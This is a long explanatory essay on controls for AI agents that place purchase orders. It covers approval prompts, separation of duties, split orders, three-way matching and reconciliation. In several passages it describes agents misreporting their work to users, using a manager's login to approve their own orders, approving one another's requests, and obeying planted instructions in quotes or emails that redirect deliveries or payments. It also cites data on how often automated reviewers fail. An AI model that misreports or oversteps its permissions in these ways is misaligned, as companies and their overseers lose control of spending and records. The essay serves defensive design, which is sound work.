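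The agent that requests approval for an order often also writes the description of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent to order a pizza. One participant added two side dishes, read in the agent's log that three items were in the basket, and believed it, although the basket held only two. Nobody had attacked the agent, and *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) likewise treats misreporting to users as a fault that agents can show without outside interference. Even an accurate summary can hide a wrong quantity, because "Restocking bearings for Plant 2" fits an order for 40, 52 or 80 bearings.

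Sometimes the request leaves out a fact the approver needs. If the agent submits the correct order twice, the planner can't recognise the duplicate unless the screen also shows that she has already bought 40 bearings today.

### What people miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Careful users could approve this often too, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they may pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single step.

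A test in which the right answer was known gives a better measure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a manager spending his department's money. Anthropic also published the study to support a feature that replaces these prompts. Still, the lower refusal rate later in a session suggests that someone with 500 requests to answer may check the later ones less carefully.

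People are also poor judges of how well they have checked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes made a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers failed to fix 43 of 71 such mistakes, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager's assurance that he reads everything is therefore weak evidence. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised, and found that even participants who were aware of a risk often failed to protect themselves.

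People were approving requests without checking them before language models existed. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell showed that people accept consent dialogs without considering them when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users attended to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of a browser warning depends strongly on its design, so a company has some reason to improve its approval requests before giving up on them.

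### Asking less often

Approvers have less to check if the purchasing system asks them only about orders that fall outside a standing approval. If the planner has approved reorders of up to 40 bearings a month from one supplier at no more than €100 each, the system can send those orders without asking.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that reused a person's earlier consent when a new action stayed within the same limits. This removed 41.9 per cent of prompts. At that rate, the manager's 500 requests would fall to about 290, which would still take him nearly two and a half hours. Standing approvals would have to cover most routine orders before he had time to study the others.

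Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four broad categories, such as spending money, and then answered about 11 prompts each.

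The first group approved 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, the second 46 per cent, and the third 67 per cent of those it saw. For the lounge pass, the rates were 32, 39 and 61 per cent. The third group's rate is partly due to selection, because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts, and Yan did not assign everyone in that group at random. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. But the second group was no stricter than the first, even though it had eight fewer prompts.

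Participants also chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. A standing approval for bearings is more useful because it specifies a supplier, a quantity and a price, so the purchasing system can apply it without further approval.

A company should not infer these terms from people's past clicks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If the manager approved 200 orders last week without reading them, software that learned from his record would treat those approvals as a permanent rule.

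### Showing what has changed

For the orders that remain, the request should show how each one differs from the original instruction. If the agent drafts an order for 52 bearings, the planner might see this:

```
You asked for:   40 x bearing-6204, at most 4000.00 EUR, Plant 2
Agent's order:   52 x bearing-6204, 4940.00 EUR, Plant 2
Differences:     12 more bearings; 940.00 EUR above your limit
Already ordered: nothing under this request
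```

Ordinary code, not the agent, should produce all four lines from the purchasing records. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes a similar display, called a semantic diff, which shows the user the formula or rule behind a change instead of listing every altered cell.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent doing office and procurement work, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the filename looked ordinary, so a reviewer could find the problem only by knowing the instruction and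 the file's history. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

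Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The final step, from the log to a statement of the combined effect, may have helped too, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the improper requests. They had only 12 decisions to make, and half the requests were improper, so a manager who sees one improper order in a few hundred would probably do worse.

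A clear display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. If the "Differences" line in the bearings request were empty, the planner might reasonably stop reading, so the line should also name anything the software could not compare, such as a delivery address missing from the company's list.

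### Separate devices and fresh authentication

OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way to request approval on another device. The agent's software sends the login server a request that identifies the planner. The server replies with a reference number and sends a notification to her phone. She authenticates there and accepts or refuses. Meanwhile, the software either checks back using the reference number or waits for the server to contact it. If she accepts, the software receives a token.

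This suits an agent that reaches a decision while the planner is away from her desk. The software can include a short message for her, but if the agent writes it, her phone shows the agent's own summary. The login server should show the order's details instead, which CIBA allows when combined with the structured permission requests of RFC 9396. The request should also expire, because a colleague may have found bearings in a storeroom by the time she looks at her phone. Zhou and Zhang note that delayed actions can outlast the approvals behind them.

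Moving the approval request to a phone gives the planner no new reason to read it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that a second device had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy confirmation screen on the first device, though it tested only simulated approvers.

Fresh authentication means proving one's identity again at the moment of approval. If the manager logged in at 8 a.m., his open session is weak evidence of who is using it at 3 p.m. The purchasing system could require a new fingerprint scan for an order that is unusually large, comes from a new supplier or has a changed address. But he can touch a sensor as absent-mindedly as he clicks a button, especially if he does it 500 times a day, so the company should reserve this step for the few orders that justify it.

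### Delays and test requests

Another option is to keep the approval button inactive for a few seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The extra time may have helped them find the mistake, or they may have needed it to fix the mistake once they had found it. A ten-second wait on each of 500 requests would add 83 minutes to the manager's work, and he could read email during each wait instead of checking the order. It would make more sense to have him type the quantity from the order, since he has to look at the number to do that, and to require this only for high-risk orders.

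A company can directly measure how attentive its approvers are by mixing test requests in with real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. It might show the manager an order for 80 bearings addressed to a stranger and record whether he refuses it. The executor must recognise the test order and never send it to a supplier, even if the manager approves it. The company should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when.

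If the manager refuses 8 out of 10 test orders, his true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, so the company would need dozens of tests to distinguish a careful approver from a mediocre one. The tests should vary, because someone who notices a wrong address may still miss a duplicate order.

Tests might also improve attention, though perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers dealt with 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants dealt with 28 per cent of the mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice could explain some of that gain.

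### What a second approver adds

Suppose the planner and the manager must both approve, and each misses 20 per cent of bad orders. Out of 100 bad orders, the planner passes 20. If the manager's mistakes are independent of hers, he misses 20 per cent of those, so 4 get through. But if he catches only half of what she missed, 10 get through. Requiring his approval still halves the failures, but two and a half times as many bad orders get through as would if their mistakes were independent.

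The planner and the manager are unlikely to make independent mistakes when they read the same summary, because whatever misled her can mislead him too. He may also take her approval as a sign that the order is fine, while she relies on him to catch her mistakes. If each became careless enough to miss 40 per cent of bad orders, 16 of the 100 would pass even if their mistakes were independent, only slightly fewer than the 20 that one careful person would let through.

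Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how two reviewers' mistakes can overlap, although one of the reviewers was software. The software allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused 13.6 per cent of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if the mistakes had been independent. They refused only six, so adding a person would have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110.

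Requiring two approvers also blocks more proper orders. With the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 24.2 per cent of improper requests and refused 14.2 per cent of proper ones. Two independent reviewers with those rates would approve about 6 per cent of improper requests but block 26 per cent of proper ones, and together they would spend twice as much time.

A second approver is most useful when he works from different evidence than the first. The planner could compare the order with her instruction, while the manager looks at the stock level, recent orders and the supplier's usual price before he sees her decision. His role must also allow him to act as a check on her.

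### Software that answers in a person's place

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. The reviewer is a language model that judges each potentially harmful action before it runs. It is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic, the software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and removes the contents of documents because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

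Its published error rates vary enormously with the test. All the figures below come from Anthropic except the last, from an outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to human testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
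| Attacks by the testing company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in an outside test | 81% |

The 17 per cent figure is most relevant to an agent that orders too much, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work did not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A purchasing reviewer could read "get Plant 2 restocked" as consent to order 80 bearings. The 81 per cent figure suggests that such a reviewer is least dependable when the instruction is vague, which is when a company most needs judgement.

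The automated reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would be two of the manager's 500 requests. It is also much better than the inattentive testers at catching obvious dangers. But Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and all these tests concern programming. A fixed rule can check the quantity of bearings more cheaply. An automated reviewer is more useful for questions that can't be written as a rule, such as whether a replacement part looks suitable, and it can put the doubtful cases at the top of the manager's list.

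A software reviewer's answer does not count as human approval, because software is not an authorised person. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as explicit confirmation by a user or a designated reviewer, but a company cannot meet that requirement by designating software. If the planner has approved reorders of up to 40 bearings, an order for 40 is approved because it meets her terms, even if the software rejects it. An order for 52 is unapproved even if the software accepts it. A manager could instead give standing approval to "anything the reviewer accepts", but nobody could tell in advance which orders that covered, and an update to the model might change which ones it accepts.

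The purchasing system should therefore record the reviewing software under its own name and version, and store its answer separately from any person's approval. If the system wrote "approved by manager" whenever the software approved an order, the company's records would again show a person's approval for orders that no person had approved.

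## Separation of duties and matching checks in purchasing and logistics

Companies divided the work of purchasing among several people long before AI agents could place orders, because an employee who controls a whole purchase can order from a supplier that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came and approve the invoice. Many companies already have controls against such fraud, but these may miss an agent's mistakes. They depend on each login belonging to one person, and some check only whether the company's documents agree with each other.

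### From Clark and Wilson to NIST

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses mainly want to keep data correct, while armies mainly want to keep it secret. They illustrated separation of duties with a purchase in four steps: authorising the order, recording the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who controls all four steps can pay an invented company for goods that never arrived. If a different person does each step, the books should match what is in the warehouse unless those people conspire.

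In the Clark-Wilson model, the system authenticates every user and keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Someone certifies that the list separates the duties. An AI agent with both the planner's and the manager's passwords defeats this separation without changing the list, because the system correctly gives each login its own permissions and the agent uses both logins.

The list need not fix each person's role permanently. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, gave an example of dynamic separation, in which a person's permissions depend partly on what he has already done. Under such a rule, the manager could request bearings himself, but somebody else would have to approve that request. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It had a sensible policy that included separation of duties but broke Clark and Wilson's rules,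 so those rules are not the only workable way to separate duties.

US government systems now follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. Its control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to support the separation. NIST notes that breaches of this separation can span several systems, so the organisation has to consider all its systems together. For example, an agent might request bearings in the purchasing system and record their arrival in the warehouse system, and neither system alone would show the conflict.

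A related control, dual authorisation, requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before the system carries it out. NIST suggests rotating these approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation does not help if an agent has obtained the login of every manager on the rota.

NIST also plans versions of the catalogue for AI, called overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, it offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. For now, each company has to work out how AC-5 applies to its agents.

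### Who controls the request and the approval

Purchasing software usually enforces separation by comparing two names. *ContextNest* (2026), which describes a system that governs which documents AI agents may use, states the rule formally for documents, requiring that whoever publishes a version not be its author. The system enforces this at the point where programs change a document's status, so nobody can bypass it by altering the user interface. In the bearings example, the same rule would reject an order that the planner had both requested and approved. It would accept the order for 80 bearings, because the planner and the manager are different principals.

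A stricter rule looks at control instead of names. A party controls a step if it can make the step happen without anyone else's agreement. For each order, let `R` be the set of parties who control the request and `A` the set who control the approval. Separation of duties holds only if the two sets have no member in common:

```
R ∩ A = ∅
```

For the order for 80 bearings, the two ways of checking give different answers:

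| | Request | Approval | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in the record | Planner | Manager | Nobody |
| Parties in control | Planner, agent | Manager, agent | Agent |

If an agent holds both the planner's login and the manager's, it controls both placing and approving an order, so the order breaks the separation-of-duties rule even though the log shows two names. If the agent would also approve an order because the planner told it to, the planner controls both steps too, whether or not she knows that the agent has the manager's login.

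The rule is very hard to satisfy literally, because an administrator who can reset both passwords controls both steps, and perhaps the administrator's boss does too. A company could reasonably treat only people who can complete both steps in their ordinary work as breaking the rule, and monitor administrators separately. NIST recommends that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function, so that an administrator who reset the manager's password could not erase the evidence.

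The company also needs to know which agents can use which credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents never run on shared credentials or on those of the person they work for, and that the company link each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its setup and behavior. If the company kept a register of agents, their credentials and their owners, software could add the agent and its owner to the two sets instead of relying only on the names in the purchasing system.

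Some designs don't let agents approve orders. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, requires that an agent's credentials not be enough to approve a high-risk change, which must be approved through a separate administrative interface. Blackburn and colleagues similarly propose that being logged in should never give a person or program authority to pay. Either rule would stop an agent from approving an order through its own account, even if that account had too many permissions. An agent with a manager's password could still approve the order unless approval also required the manager's fingerprint.

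An agent may also be able to approve its own order if it can write to the channel that carries the manager's answer. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) compared several commercial agent platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Vertex AI, and found none that enforced approval through a channel the agent could neither read nor write. The paper proposes a rival design, and the platforms may have changed since April, but a company using one of them should still check where the approval message goes.

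None of this affects the three smaller failures. The planner may approve orders of up to €5,000 by herself, so the company has chosen not to separate request from approval for an order of 52 bearings, a repeated order for 40, or an order with a false address. It could require a second person for those too, but every small purchase would then take two people's time.

### Whether two agents count as two parties

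A company might have a second agent, rather than a manager, do the first review of each order. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes two views of this arrangement. Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework recommends using several agents where compliance rules set a boundary, such as in financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. On this view, two agents are separate if each has its own credential and neither can do the other's job.

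*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that supports separation of duties. In one pattern, an agent that builds a program can't run it, and the agent that runs it can't change it. In purchasing, one agent could draft orders and another could submit them. Such patterns are optional, but L3M enforces other splits. For example, an agent can issue permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself. A purchasing department would also need to treat each agent as controlled by the agent that created it. Otherwise, an agent could create another to approve its orders.

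According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, however, a person cannot approve his own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". The reorder agent might send the approving agent a persuasive message, or just ask it to approve, and the log would show two agents and no conflict.

Both views can hold, depending on what the agents share. If one employee writes the instructions for both, that employee controls the request and the approval, which breaks the formal rule. Running both on the same language model doesn't by itself give anyone in the company control of both steps, but it may lead the agents to make the same mistakes, as the two agents running the Wall Street Journal's vending machine did. Two such agents could pass the test for separate control and still offer little protection against a false line in a quote. Giving the second agent only the planner's request and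 the structured order, with no supplier documents, would improve that protection.

Software can also check for approvals that agents obtain from one another. Among the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, SEAgent checks a graph of agents' interactions for predefined patterns, and Bounded Agents keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations of actions. A company could forbid an agent from approving an order if the requester had sent that agent a message. The guarantee in Bounded Agents assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time, so it may not hold for simultaneous requests.

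Jing tested an architecture with separate planning, checking, executing and auditing roles, which cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. The tests used computer commands, not purchases, and excluded collusion between agents, so they do not show whether two purchasing agents would check each other properly. Even if the agents did, the second agent's approval would not count as the manager's.

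### Approval limits and split orders

An approval limit is the largest order a person may approve alone. The planner's limit is €5,000 and bearings cost €95 each, so she can approve up to 52 of them, 12 more than she wanted. The limit lets through the order for 52, both copies of the order for 40, and the order with the false address. Its only purpose is to send orders above €5,000 to the manager, as it does with the order for 80.

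Order splitting means placing several smaller orders to avoid the approval a larger one would need, such as ordering 40 bearings twice instead of 80 at once. The supplier would receive the same two orders if a planner who wanted only 40 bearings accidentally duplicated the order. An agent might split an order after the purchasing system refuses the larger one, simply because two smaller orders complete the task.

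US federal employees can use a purchase card for small purchases without seeking competing bids. The ceiling for these "micro-purchases" was $2,500 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. A higher ceiling reduces the temptation to split an order to stay under it, but also increases how much one person can buy unchecked.

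Section 13.003(c)(2) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation bans buyers from splitting a requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" stay within a simpler procedure. This is based on the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations, which the site last checked on 9 February 2026. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025), a marked-up comparison, shows that the government has been rewriting this part of the regulation, so the rule's wording or location may change.

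To apply such a ban, an auditor has to know what the whole requirement was. *Split Purchases*, a section of a US government purchase-card manual, defines it as the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. If a cardholder buys things as needs come up, each purchase is a separate requirement. If the cardholder collects requests and buys once a day, the requirement is everything requested that day. The manual calls a purchase split only if the cardholder broke it down intentionally.

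Intention is a poor test for an agent because its stated reason for placing two orders may be invented, and there may be no other evidence of its reason. The planner's request is better evidence. If she asked for 80 bearings and the agent placed two orders for 40 each, then whatever the agent writes in the notes, the requirement was 80.

Auditors keep finding split purchases. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit of the US Department of Veterans Affairs in which a cardholder was found to have bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then 16 more from the same vendor at the same price 22 minutes later. Another cardholder divided an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes. The auditors also found 91 improper micro-purchases of services, worth about $218,000 in total and averaging roughly $2,400. They blamed approving officials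 for not adequately monitoring the cardholders.

Such purchases don't stand out by size. Cardholders at the US National Archives made 11,153 purchases totaling $5,095,464 in the 2024 fiscal year, an average of about $457 each, according to the *Performance Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), commissioned by the agency's inspector general. An audit can also come late, and an agent could place a great many orders in the meantime. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) reported in April 2026 that cardholders had split several transactions to get around their limits.

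A running total catches a split before the second order goes out. When an order arrives, the purchasing system adds the value of recent orders for the same need and compares the sum with the limit:

```
when an order arrives:
    related = orders in the past 30 days
              for the same item and the same plant
    total   = value of this order + value of related orders
    if total > the planner's limit:
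        send the order and the list of related orders to the manager
```

The first order for 40 bearings brings the total to €3,800 and goes through. The second takes the total over the limit, to €7,600, so the manager sees both orders. The rule also catches accidental duplicates, because it applies whatever the reason for the second order.

The system should look for related orders by item and plant, not by requester or supplier. Otherwise an agent could split an order and place the second half under a colleague's login or with another supplier. This check would still miss an equivalent bearing with another part number, so the system also needs a list of interchangeable parts. If the system totals orders over one day, it misses an order that the agent repeats the next morning, while a 30-day total sends some ordinary monthly reorders to the manager. If the planner has given standing approval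 for those reorders, the system can count them against the terms of that approval instead.

Running totals do nothing about a single order for 52. Nor do they notice a wrong address.

### Supplier records and bank details

A company's supplier record holds each supplier's name, address and bank account. Usually, the people who place orders cannot add a supplier or change its details, and a second person confirms each change. Before accepting a new bank account, that person calls the supplier on a number the company already had, because a fraudulent message announcing the change would include the thief's own number.

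This control would not catch any of the four failures, because none involves a false supplier. It is still useful because the weakness that produced the false address could just as easily produce a false bank account. Suppose a thief hacks the supplier's email account and changes the quote to include new bank details. If the agent can edit supplier records, it may enter the new account. The company would then pay €3,800 to the thief and still owe the supplier, even though the order, delivery and invoice were all genuine.

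PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines powers that companies have spent decades separating. It describes an emerging principle that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money. A company can undo this separation by accident when it buys an automated assistant for its accounts department, because each permission looks useful when an administrator grants it.

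The agent can still read the supplier's notice, fill in a proposed change and attach the original message. An employee then calls the supplier to confirm the change and enters the new account. The company should protect its own delivery addresses in the same way, since an agent that can edit the address list could make any address pass a check against that list.

### What three-way matching compares

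Three-way matching, the comparison of order, receipt and invoice before payment, catches a supplier who sends 38 bearings and charges for 40, or who charges more than the agreed price. Here is what it does with the four failures:

| Failure | Purchase order | Goods received at Plant 2 | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many bearings | 52 | 52 | 52, for €4,940 | Pays |
| Repeated order | 40, twice | 40, twice | 40 for €3,800, twice | Pays both |
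| False address | 40 | None | 40, for €3,800 | Holds payment |
| Order approved with the manager's login | 80 | 80 | 80, for €7,600 | Pays |

Three of the four pass the match because the supplier delivered and charged for exactly what the agent ordered. The planner's request for 40 bearings is not among the documents compared. A check for duplicate invoices doesn't catch the repeated order either, because the supplier issues two invoices with different numbers for two real deliveries.

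The match stops payment for the order with the false address, since Plant 2 has no bearings to record. But by then the bearings are gone, and the supplier can show that it delivered them where the order said. The result also depends on who records the delivery. If the agent has access to the warehouse system and enters a receipt based on the supplier's delivery note, all three documents match and the company pays. For this reason, Clark and Wilson assign ordering and recording arrivals to different people.

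An invoice can pass the match even when it exceeds the planner's ceiling. Under the 8 per cent tolerance in Microsoft's example policy, the company would pay an invoice for 40 bearings at €102.60 each, a total of €4,104, although her ceiling was €4,000. The company could set a narrower tolerance, or apply the ceiling to the invoice as well as to the order.

### Deliveries, stock and carriers

The false address makes checks on shipments more important than checks on payments, because a company has weeks to stop a payment but perhaps only a day or two to stop a lorry. The company can check the address against its own list. The supplier can also check it against a list the two companies agreed in advance, and refuse to ship anywhere else until someone confirms the new address. The supplier's check works if a third party planted the false line in the quote, but not if the supplier did.

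The delivery address can also change after the order is placed. Suppose the agent orders 40 bearings for Plant 2, and every check passes. The next day, the agent reads an email from someone claiming that Plant 2's loading dock is closed, so it asks the carrier to deliver to a warehouse across town. Many carriers let customers redirect parcels in transit, and the purchasing system may have no record of the change. The company should therefore deny the agent access to its carrier account or limit redirection to addresses on the company's own list. Redirecting to any other address changes the order the planner approved, so she should have to approve it again.

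A three-way match cannot check transfers of goods the company already owns, because they involve no supplier or invoice. For example, if Plant 5 has 40 spare bearings, the agent might arrange a transfer. The usual control is a release, which is an instruction from someone with authority over the stock. The storekeeper hands nothing over without one. Someone other than the storekeeper keeps the stock records, and staff count the stock from time to time.

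An agent with permission both to release stock and to write it off could hide missing stock from a count. It might release 40 bearings to a false address, find that the stock no longer matches the record, and write off 40 as damaged so that the two agree. It could do this without any dishonest purpose if its task included keeping the stock records tidy. The agent should therefore not have both permissions.

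Thieves sometimes steal goods at pick-up by posing as the driver that a customer or carrier has sent, so a careful warehouse checks the driver's identity, the vehicle and a collection number against the booking. If an AI agent booked the freight, it has the collection number and could give it to anyone who asked convincingly. It could also accept a late message that names a different haulier. The warehouse should therefore get the number and any change of driver directly from the carrier, through an account or telephone number that it already uses. This check would not prevent the loss of the bearings with the false address, because the carrier's real driver would deliver them there.

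Receiving staff can catch some mistakes that no system flags. A storekeeper at Plant 2 who unloads 40 bearings on Monday and 40 more on Tuesday may well ask whether someone ordered them twice. He is less likely to question a single delivery of 52. If he refuses the second delivery of 40, the company has to negotiate a return, which is usually better than keeping bearings it didn't want.

These controls are old and mostly simple, but apparently no 2026 study, product or official guidance tests agents against the controls on stock release, carrier pick-up or redirection. Work on purchasing agents has focused on permission and payment. A company that lets an agent arrange deliveries will have to run its own tests, for instance by sending the agent a false notice that a dock has closed and seeing how it responds.

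### Confirming the order with a known contact

A supplier that doubts an order can check with the buyer. This check is useful only if the supplier uses contact details it had before the order arrived and reaches a person who knows what the company wanted. The person or AI agent that placed the order may have provided the telephone number or email address on it.

If the supplier reads the order for 80 bearings back to the planner, she will say that she asked for 40, even if the manager's name is on the approval. She will also recognise the repeated order and the false address. She would spot the order for 52 just as easily, but the supplier may see no reason to call about it. The buyer and supplier could agree in advance that the supplier will call about a new address, a quantity well above the usual one, or a second order for the same item within a few days.

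Asking the buyer to confirm an order is a weaker check if the agent can read and answer the planner's email. A supplier might write, "Please confirm 80 bearings," and receive a confirmation from the same agent that ordered the wrong quantity. The supplier would reasonably believe it had checked with the buyer, so the company would find it harder to dispute the order. Confirmation requests need to go to a telephone or mailbox that the agent can't use.

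Companies are already using agents for this step. SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026) describes a Danish wholesaler that sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. Around 60 per cent of the suppliers' confirmations arrive as unstructured documents such as PDFs. Agents now read these, compare them with the purchase orders and flag delays, changed quantities and different prices. SAP, whose software the agents run on, says that changes now reach the company's records almost immediately instead of after hours or days, and that staff can concentrate on difficult orders.

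This matching check works like the one on invoices. If a supplier confirmed 38 bearings on an order for 40, the software would catch the difference before anything shipped. If the purchase order wrongly listed 52 and the supplier confirmed 52, the software would find no difference. An employee reading the confirmation might have noticed that 52 was an unusual number of bearings for Plant 2, though he might have missed it with hundreds of confirmations to process each day. The wholesaler could keep some chance of catching such errors by having the software also flag confirmed orders that differ from what a plant usually buys and send them to the person named as the requester.

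## Finding unapproved orders in the records

A company can search for unapproved orders by comparing every order it sent with a record of what people approved. This comparison, called reconciliation, is more reliable than counting on a storekeeper to remember the usual quantities and happen to notice that 52 bearings is unusual. It can also find unapproved orders that look normal, but it requires approval records that the agent cannot write or change.

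### Matching orders to approvals

The approval record could be the text the planner signed on her phone, or the terms she confirmed when she made the request. The list of orders should come from the executor that sends them to suppliers, and not from the agent's account of its own work. The query might look like this:

```
for each order sent, oldest first:
    approval = the record with the same request number,
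               made before the order was sent

    if approval records for that period are missing:
        list as "cannot tell"
    else if there is no approval:
        list as "no approval"
    else if any field of the order breaks the approved terms:
        list as "different contents", with those fields
    else if the approver may not approve this amount:
        list as "approver lacked authority"
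    else if earlier orders have used up the approval:
        list as "approval already used"
    else:
        count this order against the approval

for each approval that no order has used:
    list as "approved but not sent"
```

Suppose the planner's terms are on record under request 318, and the agent's orders all carry that number. The results depend heavily on which approval record the company uses:

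| Order | Using the purchasing system's approval field | Using the planner's confirmed terms |
|---|---|---|
| 52 bearings | No finding: approved by planner | Different contents: quantity and total |
| 40 bearings, twice | No finding: both approved by planner | Second order: approval already used |
| 40 bearings to the false address | No finding: approved by planner | Different contents: address |
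| 80 bearings | No finding: approved by manager | Different contents: quantity and total |

The approval field is useless here because the agent filled it in, using the planner's or the manager's login. If the agent had filed the order for 80 under a new request number, the query would list it as unapproved, as long as real approvals require a signature from the manager's phone.

Each approval record needs a request number, the approved contents and the approver's identity. Without the request number, a query that checks orders against approvals has to match them by item and date, and might pair a duplicate order for bearings with a colleague's approval for 40 bearings. If the record contains only the word "approved", an order for 52 bearings passes even if the approver agreed to a different quantity. Without the approver's identity, the query can't check the approver's spending limit or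 detect that the approver was software.

Nobody should be able to edit the record of what was approved. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) analysed purchasing records and found requisitions that staff had changed after approval to match the amounts on the orders. A query comparing the edited requisitions with the orders would have found no difference. The agent must not write the record either, since it could enter 52 there too. Instead, the planner can confirm the terms in the approval app, or the chat software can store her message before the agent receives it.

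The same analysis found orders that had skipped every approval step. Staff entered them in the purchasing system only after the supplier's invoice arrived. An agent could similarly place orders by email without recording them in the system, so the company should also compare suppliers' confirmations and invoices with the executor's list.

An order with no approval record may still have been approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the complete log of the server that issues permissions contained no approval, which disproves the claim. For another, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody could tell whether a person had approved the email. The pseudo-code treats lost approval records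 the same way.

Zhao also proves that one exception can disprove such a claim, but no amount of evidence from the agent can establish it, because the agent might have left an action out. Before the planner's employer can say it had no unapproved orders last month, it needs a complete list of orders from a source the agent doesn't control.

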